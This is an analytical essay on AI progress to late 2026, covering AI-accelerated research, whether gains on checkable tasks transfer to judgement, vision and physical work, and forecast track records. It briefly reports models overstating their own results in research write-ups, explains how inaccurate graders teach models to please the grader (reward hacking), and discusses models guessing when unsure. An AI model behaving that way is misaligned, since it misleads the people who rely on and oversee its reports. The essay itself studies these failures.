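In the starting case, the lab makes eight months' worth of algorithmic progress in three months, which puts it five months ahead of schedule. If efficiency normally doubles every eight months, efficiency is then about 1.5 times what it would have been. The next improvement is harder by an amount that depends on r, the returns to research. If r is 2, the required uplift rises from 7 to about 11, close to Cotra's figure. If r is 1, it rises to 17 after three months and 40 after six.

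Nobody at Anthropic reports being forty times faster. So if AI has doubled the pace for half a year, either the returns to research are better than r = 1 or another assumption is wrong. A shorter or smaller speed-up would avoid this contradiction.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a different lesson about the second step. He thinks a doubling rules out strong versions of some economists' argument that labs would soon run short of computation for experiments, so that extra labour would hardly help. He thinks a shortage could still come later. Ruling out even the strong versions depends on METR's central estimate. If a shortage prevented algorithms from improving more than twice as fast as before, overall progress in the starting case could still speed up 1.6 times, well within METR's range. Davidson also thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress had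 become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If so, the researchers needed less help from AI than Cotra's calculation implies.

### What the staff report

Cotra compares her figure of 10 with informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

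The polls measure labour uplift, so their figure of 12 doesn't contradict METR's figure of 2 for overall progress. The close match with Cotra's 10 is only weak support, because reasonable changes to her assumptions give anything from 2 to 40. It is more informative to run the calculation in reverse, from labour uplift to overall progress. Without diminishing returns, an uplift of 12 in the starting case makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast if the staff overestimated their uplift by a factor of two, and 1.4 times as fast if they overestimated it by a factor of four. Even quite inflated answers would therefore be compatible with a real acceleration.

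There are good reasons to think such answers are inflated. In an earlier trial, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". When the company reported a fourfold productivity uplift in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

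A few enthusiasts can also pull the average reported uplift well above the median. Heavy users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean of over 3, according to a comment relayed by wunan on the forum LessWrong.

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. If a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of other work, then eliminating coding time would let them finish only twice as many projects and produce twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that the other work doesn't limit output so strictly.

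Kwa's argument depends on the new code being as concise and useful as the old. When code becomes easier to write, people also write it for ideas they would once have rejected, and a commenter on Kwa's post objected that testing more ideas doesn't necessarily lead to finding more good ones. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The amount of code researchers write is fairly good evidence that AI has changed how they work, but much weaker evidence of how much more they discover.

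### Giving AI the researcher's job

A more direct approach is to give AI a research task and see how well it does. The results vary greatly by type of research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't score higher by being better at programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

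This bears on Cotra's second step. If Anthropic's researchers got the same benefit by letting Claude choose their experiments, each unit of computation would accomplish 2.3 times as much. In the starting case, researchers would then have to work only about 3 times as fast, instead of 7, to double overall progress. They might not get that benefit, because someone had already chosen the eight tasks, and much of a senior researcher's value lies in deciding which questions deserve the computation.

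In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

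The comparison sets a somewhat high bar for the models, because the human method was one that had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved little. The overstated write-ups are still a problem, because if people have to check every result an AI reports, they lose some of the time it saves.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The study is more useful for showing that the agents' failures came after the engineering.

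In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's everyday AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Such ratings need an independent check, given how Epoch AI's models described their own work.

If the 26% of work that AI leads took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, they would get 1.35 times as much done. For a labour uplift of 10, AI would also have to make people 7.4 times faster at the other 74%. Cotra's figure therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps with work that people still lead.

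Anthropic also tests whether a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores as 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Anyone judging the company's progress by the release of Mythos 5 alone could have concluded that its models were getting worse on this test, although the unreleased model scored higher than both.

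METR's assessment is compatible with the failures that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found, because they measured different things. METR measured how fast a whole company improves its models, with people choosing the goals, catching mistakes and discarding bad results. The other two studies measured what AI can do when it has to produce the result itself. A lab could double its pace by running many more experiments, even if no AI could invent an important method alone. METR, looking from the inside, also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

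The failures are harder to reconcile with a labour uplift of 10 or 12. If a fifth of a researcher's work is original thinking and judgement that AI can't yet speed up, the uplift can't exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes. In the starting case, an uplift of 5 still makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate could therefore be about right even if Cotra and Anthropic's staff have overestimated how much faster the researchers have become.

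Whether the pace can keep rising depends on that last fifth. *TasteVal* suggests that AI is quickly taking over part of it, at least where someone has already set the question and a computer can score the answer. Epoch AI's test of the newest models can't show whether AI can do the rest, because those models had already learned the method they were supposed to invent. The next test will need an unpublished method.

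## Whether gains on checkable problems carry over to other work

A task is checkable if a computer can score the result quickly and automatically. For example, Epoch AI could ask models to invent a training method because a computer can measure how well such a method works. AI's measured gains are steepest on checkable tasks, mainly in programming and mathematics. But nurses and newspaper editors can't run a program to find out whether their work was good, and teachers may not know for years. Any claim that AI will exceed people across tasks covers their work too, so it depends on whether the skill AI gains on checkable tasks carries over to the rest.

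### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The developer gives a model a problem, the model writes several separate attempts, and a checker scores each one, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely. In a simple version, the strength of that push for attempt i is

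A_i = r_i − m

where r_i is the attempt's score and m is the average score of all the attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, m is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing.

This takes a huge number of attempts, so scoring has to be fast. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, a program that scores one attempt a second would finish in 28 hours. Experts who need half an hour per attempt would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. Some results also arrive too late to be useful. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

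Scoring also has to be accurate, as it is with a proof checker. Suppose 5% of attempts are good and the grader is wrong 10% of the time. Out of every hundred attempts, it will approve 4.5 good ones and 9.5 bad ones. About two-thirds of what it rewards is then bad, and the model learns to produce whatever the grader approves instead of doing the task.

Developers can partly solve this problem by having another AI grade the answers. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's models to grade the answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and when they audited the answers it had marked wrong, only 3% were possibly right. But that grader had an answer key or a list of criteria for every question. There may be no key for an essay or a business plan, and the grader then needs the same judgement that the training is supposed to teach.

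### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking people. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, but says many mathematicians could still doubt that it meant much for research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers and research is about open questions.

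On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs. The computation behind each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per full solution was between $1,700 and $17,000, at most a few months of a mathematician's pay.

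A 6% success rate is excellent for open math problems because mathematicians can check each proof and discard the failures before anyone relies on them. For 42% of the results, a computer had already checked the whole proof in Lean. In most jobs, a typical attempt has to be good, not just the best of many. An accountant whose reports were right 6% of the time, with no sign of which ones, would do more harm than good.

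A raw count of solved problems can mislead because many open problems are obscure. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and a website tracks their status. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the site changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the recent wave of solutions, and that some had been solved years earlier.

The most useful count is therefore of prominent problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions measures fame more than difficulty, and AI companies have good reason to spend the most computation on famous problems, so the count may exaggerate how fast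 AI is solving ordinary ones. But even if half of the 32 were discounted, the six-month total would still be four times the previous record for a full year.

djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share of AI results in the OpenAI release, 78 out of 372. Both findings count against some people's suspicion that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which a computer can look for by searching through millions of candidates.

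The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result shows that an expert and a model together did something no expert had managed in 167 years, and that the model did much of the hard part, but it doesn't show that a model alone would have found the proof.

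There is also evidence that these abilities aren't limited to proofs that a computer can check. In a test called First Proof, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems by hand. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven. The October proofs also used more than brute force. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose reactions appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. He found it in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", where he hadn't thought to use it himself.

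This is good evidence that skill carries over within mathematics, from contest puzzles to research and from one field to another. It is weaker evidence about other work, because even a proof written in ordinary English is either right or wrong, and experts usually agree which.

The value of the new results is harder to judge. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. In August, METR (2026) had found that submissions of new papers in some areas of mathematics had doubled in less than a year, but that AI's contribution was difficult to value. METR also found that the number of known software flaws was growing much faster than the number that attackers were known to have exploited, and that severe flaws had increased less than minor ones. AI seems to increase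 the total number of findings more than the number of important ones, at least at first.

People also supplied the questions. OpenAI could test its model on 4,000 problems because mathematicians had spent more than a century writing down precisely what they wanted to know. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes choosing what is interesting as "a final stronghold" for human mathematicians. Most other professions lack such a stock of precise questions, and deciding what to ask is a large part of their work.

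### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 suite included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had still improved a great deal. Faisal said that every model's evaluation designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". That evidently wasn't enough for METR to adopt a design.

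The evaluation-design result would be more informative with a human comparison. METR's staff know which questions they have already tried to answer and which ideas have failed, and a capable outsider without this knowledge might also propose nothing they wanted. If METR would use one in twenty proposals from outside researchers, a model as good as those researchers would still have about a 60% chance of producing ten proposals that METR wouldn't use.

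The result on philosophical arguments gives more reason to doubt that AI's skills will spread quickly. If models could score arguments as well as people can, developers could use them as graders to train other models on work that has no answer key. Until they can, that training will tend to reward arguments that merely look good. Philosophy is an extreme case, though, since philosophers themselves often disagree about which arguments are good. Grading a market report or a lesson plan may be easier.

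The division of labour at OpenAI in September 2026 was much as these tests would suggest. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

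But whether a task is checkable doesn't fully explain where AI fails, because AI also fails at some tasks that a computer can score. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which coding agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code is very easy to check, by testing whether it gives the right output fast enough, while monitoring a training run takes more interpretation. The coding tasks may simply be harder, or they may depend on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that the agents lacked.

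### Easy questions and confident guesses

AI also fails, often unpredictably, at things almost anyone can do. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' average score fell from about 97% to 86% when they had to be right every time.

A model that scores 86% on this test would score much higher on easy questions in general, because the test includes only questions that a leading model had already gotten wrong. The test is more useful for showing the pattern of failures.

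Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do best on the kinds people found hardest. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found very easy. If a person can do advanced mathematics, we can safely assume they can count a bunch of keys, but we can't assume that of a model.

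A model's success on one question is also weak evidence that it will get the next one right. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four near-identical ones, it usually failed just one and got the other three right on every try. About half of the lost reliability came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question would expose the inconsistent answers but not the consistently wrong ones. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered version it was given.

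A model that doesn't know an answer can still be dependable if it says so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. It reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

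Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. On the rest, the first answers wrongly 59% of the time and the second 4%, and both otherwise decline to answer. About 20% of the first model's answers will be false, against less than 2% of the second's. Although both get the same number right, a lawyer could rely on the second with occasional checks but would have to verify everything from the first.

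Checkable training can itself encourage guessing, an argument that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 both for a wrong one and for "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

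p > k / (1 + k)

With k at 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with k at 9, more than 90% sure. So developers can reduce guessing by changing the scoring. The large differences between companies suggest that guessing depends more on what each company trains for than on how capable its models are. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses the most of these four models, but it was also the most reliable of all on *Humanity's First Exam*.

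### Paid work

Two tests from the autumn of 2025, both meant to measure professional work directly, produced very different results. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, the leading system matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Human reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

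The tests involve different kinds of work. A GDPval task comes with the files and instructions it needs, and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Graders compare the result with a professional's version, so an agent can score well by being slightly better half the time and much worse the other half. The freelance projects were often longer and included animation, product design and architectural drawings. For these, an agent has to look at what it has made, notice errors such as a chair leg going through the floor, and fix them. Models still lack the visual skills this requires, even on much simpler questions.

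GDPval scores then rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The 2.5% result on the freelance projects predates a year of fast progress, so it is weak evidence about the agents of December 2026. The gap between the results of two tests published a month apart is more informative, because it shows how much an estimate of AI's ability to do "professional work" depends on how well someone has defined and prepared the work beforehand.

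Pay doesn't seem to predict how hard a job is for AI either. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Better-paid freelance jobs usually take longer, so one might expect them to be harder for AI. METR's researcher didn't know why there was no correlation.

### Physical work

A robot's task can be easy to check and still hard to learn. Anyone can see whether a robot has made a cup of coffee, but the January 2026 METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for real-world coffee-making at about two minutes. GPT-5, a model of about the same age, has a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's software tasks.

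Part of the reason is that physical practice takes more time and labour. If an attempt at making coffee takes five minutes, one robot running day and night needs almost a year for 100,000 attempts, and someone has to clean up after the failed ones. With enough chips, a model can write 100,000 short programs in an afternoon. Developers can run many robots at once or let them practise in simulation, but a simulated kitchen is inaccurate in many small ways, such as how a wet cup slips.

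Driverless cars are the furthest advanced. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

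Both facts can be true of the same car because most miles are routine, and a driver that never gets tired or drunk will do better than people on average. A closed freeway with police parked across it is rare, but any adult would know to stop. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, so it has taken 17 years to get this far with a single physical skill. Much of that time was spent on rare cases, which newer methods may handle faster. Even so, driving is the best example of an ability that looked close for over a decade and kept taking longer.

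### A lag or a different curve

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some think AI is improving at everything but started further behind on some things, so those gaps will close a few years later. Others think some abilities are improving more slowly because nobody has found a way to train them as effectively.

METR found similar growth in other fields, from very different starting levels, which supports the idea of a lag. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, partly because of poor perception. If both horizons double every 4.3 months, computer use is about two to two and a half years behind. If they double every seven months, it is three to four years behind. Delays of this length matter much more for whether AI will match people before 2028 than for whether it will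 do so by 2035.

The choice of tasks weakens this argument. In the same note, METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A test built that way will nearly always show fast progress. A task that AI won't manage until 2045 would produce only zeros until then, and few people would publish it. So when scores rise steeply on every benchmark in a collection, it may mean that every ability is improving, or that nobody has made benchmarks for the ones that aren't.

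*Humanity's First Exam* tested two versions of some models, which allows a small check on vision, one of the lagging abilities. These versions all came out between late July and late November 2026. The scores are the share of question groups on which the model was right every time.

| Older and newer version | Mathematical and rule-following questions | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5% to 98.3% | 73.9% to 90.2% |
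| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.8% to 83.3% | 30.5% to 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.6% to 76.8% | 29.2% to 42.0% |

Visual scores rose by more percentage points in all three pairs. Measured by the odds of success, which allow for how close a score already is to 100%, vision still improved faster for Claude and Gemini, but more slowly for GPT. These results suggest that the gap is closing, which counts against the view that vision is not improving. However, the data cover only a few months and have margins of error of around ten points either way. Developers may also have trained specifically for such questions after seeing people on social media mock their models for miscounting.

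Nothing comparable exists for judgement. METR's evaluation-design task has only two data points, a year apart, and both are verbal ratings. They show improvement but not its rate, because no one can say how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above", or how far either is from the work of a good researcher. *TasteVal* has more data points and found research taste doubling in efficiency every three months, but a computer could score its tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks involving judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The existing data are far from enough to show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding.

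Progress on other work may follow the same curve as progress on checkable problems after a lag, or it may follow a slower curve. One reason to expect a lag is that mathematics was also once thought to be out of reach for language models, yet they went from contest problems to research in little more than a year. Judgement also involves several skills, and some of them, such as predicting which experiment will work, can be checked by running the experiment. One reason to expect a slower curve is that the training method behind most recent gains works worst where judgement matters most. The tasks OpenAI's agents can do with 80% reliability have also barely grown longer. For vision, the evidence makes a lag more likely. For judgement, and even more for physical work, a slower curve seems at least as likely.

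How much this matters to workers depends on how many jobs need the lagging abilities. The screen Mertens and colleagues used removed most physical work but only 37% of occupational tasks. Those tasks, however, are spread across many jobs. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, so roughly 63% include something that someone has to do on site. An AI could therefore handle most tasks in the economy and still be unable to fully take over most jobs.

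No similar count exists for judgement, and it would be hard to make one. A catalogue can list "prepare budget reports" as a task, but not the moment when an accountant decides a figure looks wrong and phones the supplier. That may take two minutes a week and still be the reason the company employs an accountant. AI research is unusual in needing almost no physical work, so judgement is the main lagging ability that could hold back its automation.

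## Whose forecasts have held up

Bengio says that AI has developed faster than he and others had imagined. Memories of past expectations are unreliable, but many researchers and forecasters wrote down dates and probabilities in advance. These forecasts mostly support Bengio's claim for the years since 2022, particularly in mathematics and programming, but they are much less help in deciding whom to believe about the next ten years.

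### What AI researchers expected

The longest record comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, who had recently published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, and had 2,778 respondents. Researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so including them doesn't explain why the forecasts changed.

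Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then averaged each year's probabilities across people. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task (HLMI) | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
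|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT, and by thirteen in the sixteen months or so between the next two surveys. Before ChatGPT, researchers had often been too optimistic by their own later judgement. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, they eventually gave 15 a later date and only 3 an earlier one. The claim that AI keeps beating expectations therefore fits the period since 2022 much better than the years before.

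The dates for occupations were more than sixty years later than those for tasks in all three surveys, which is puzzling because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 774 people who answered about occupations first had to consider four particular jobs and name one likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people were thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

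When naming a job that would go last, 91 people chose one in computing or mathematics, more than in any other category. AI has since advanced fastest in exactly that kind of work. (One of the four jobs they had just considered was AI researcher, which may have prompted the answer.)

A second framing effect came from how the question about dates was worded. Half of the researchers gave the year by which HLMI had a certain chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance for a certain year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. That difference is larger than the thirteen-year change between surveys. But both surveys used both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Opinion did shift, though it is hard to say from what date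 to what date.

The 2047 date also depends heavily on how the answers are analysed, including how they are averaged. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median person instead of the average and combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, though he isn't at all sure that the median is the better choice. For 2048, the middle half of the researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. He also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

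Narrower questions are easier to check. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for solving a famous problem was about 2054. That forecast was already failing when the results came out in 2026, because OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems that September.

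The error is even larger than those dates suggest. The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year of deciding to. If the 2024 survey used the same definition, the milestone arrived by about September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered. No robot on sale can yet do the house wiring, which they expected a decade before the milestone.

AI researchers know how AI works, but most have little practice at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field. That bias would make their forecasts too early, but their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late.

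*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests many are uneasy about the pace, but their answers express a preference, so they can't be scored as a forecast.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

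Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). If forecasting skill were enough to predict AI progress, they should have done better than AI researchers.

They did worse in a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. On four questions about AI, including scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of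 that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

These forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes, depending on the group, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In June 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for new forecasts every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry staff. *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the first three rounds, reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of questions and more on 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress when they disagreed. Experts' professions made almost no difference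 to their forecasts, although people often assume that economists are more sceptical than AI company staff.

All three groups underestimated progress in mathematics. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasts for programming were similarly low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by 2030. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

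One forecast for the end of 2026 nearly came true while the survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel how long AI's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

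In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires 1.4 doublings, which would take about six months at the recent pace on METR's tasks and under ten months at the earlier pace. The experts' date therefore implies a sharp slowdown, unless some of them expected METR's measurements to stop being usable first.

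By then the superforecasters had become slightly bolder than the experts and had revised their views more. When they were asked in 2025 to rank AI's likely impact by 2040, the largest group compared it to a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group chose a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

Both groups still expected AGI to take decades. LEAP defined it as AI on sale that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But they gave these dates on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts gave that an 80% chance. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only around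 2057.

### A badly worded question

LEAP asked its expert panel what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for reality. In that scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days. The panel's answer of 23% became LEAP's most quoted early result, but it was quoted as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, a mistake that readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed.

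Predicting how a panel will vote on an outcome is different from estimating the outcome's probability. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their prediction for the "rapid" vote would then be the weighted average, 26%. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid".

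The institute corrected its wording, but it can't tell how many of the panel had misread the question in the same way. The question relied on votes because anyone can count them, whereas people may still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A critical post on the same forum also objected that the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, with no "none of these" option for someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario. These criticisms don't affect the benchmark forecasts, which used other questions.

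### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. Revenue here is annualised, meaning what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
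| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

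Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel, but scores on both benchmarks rose faster than he expected. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such results. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

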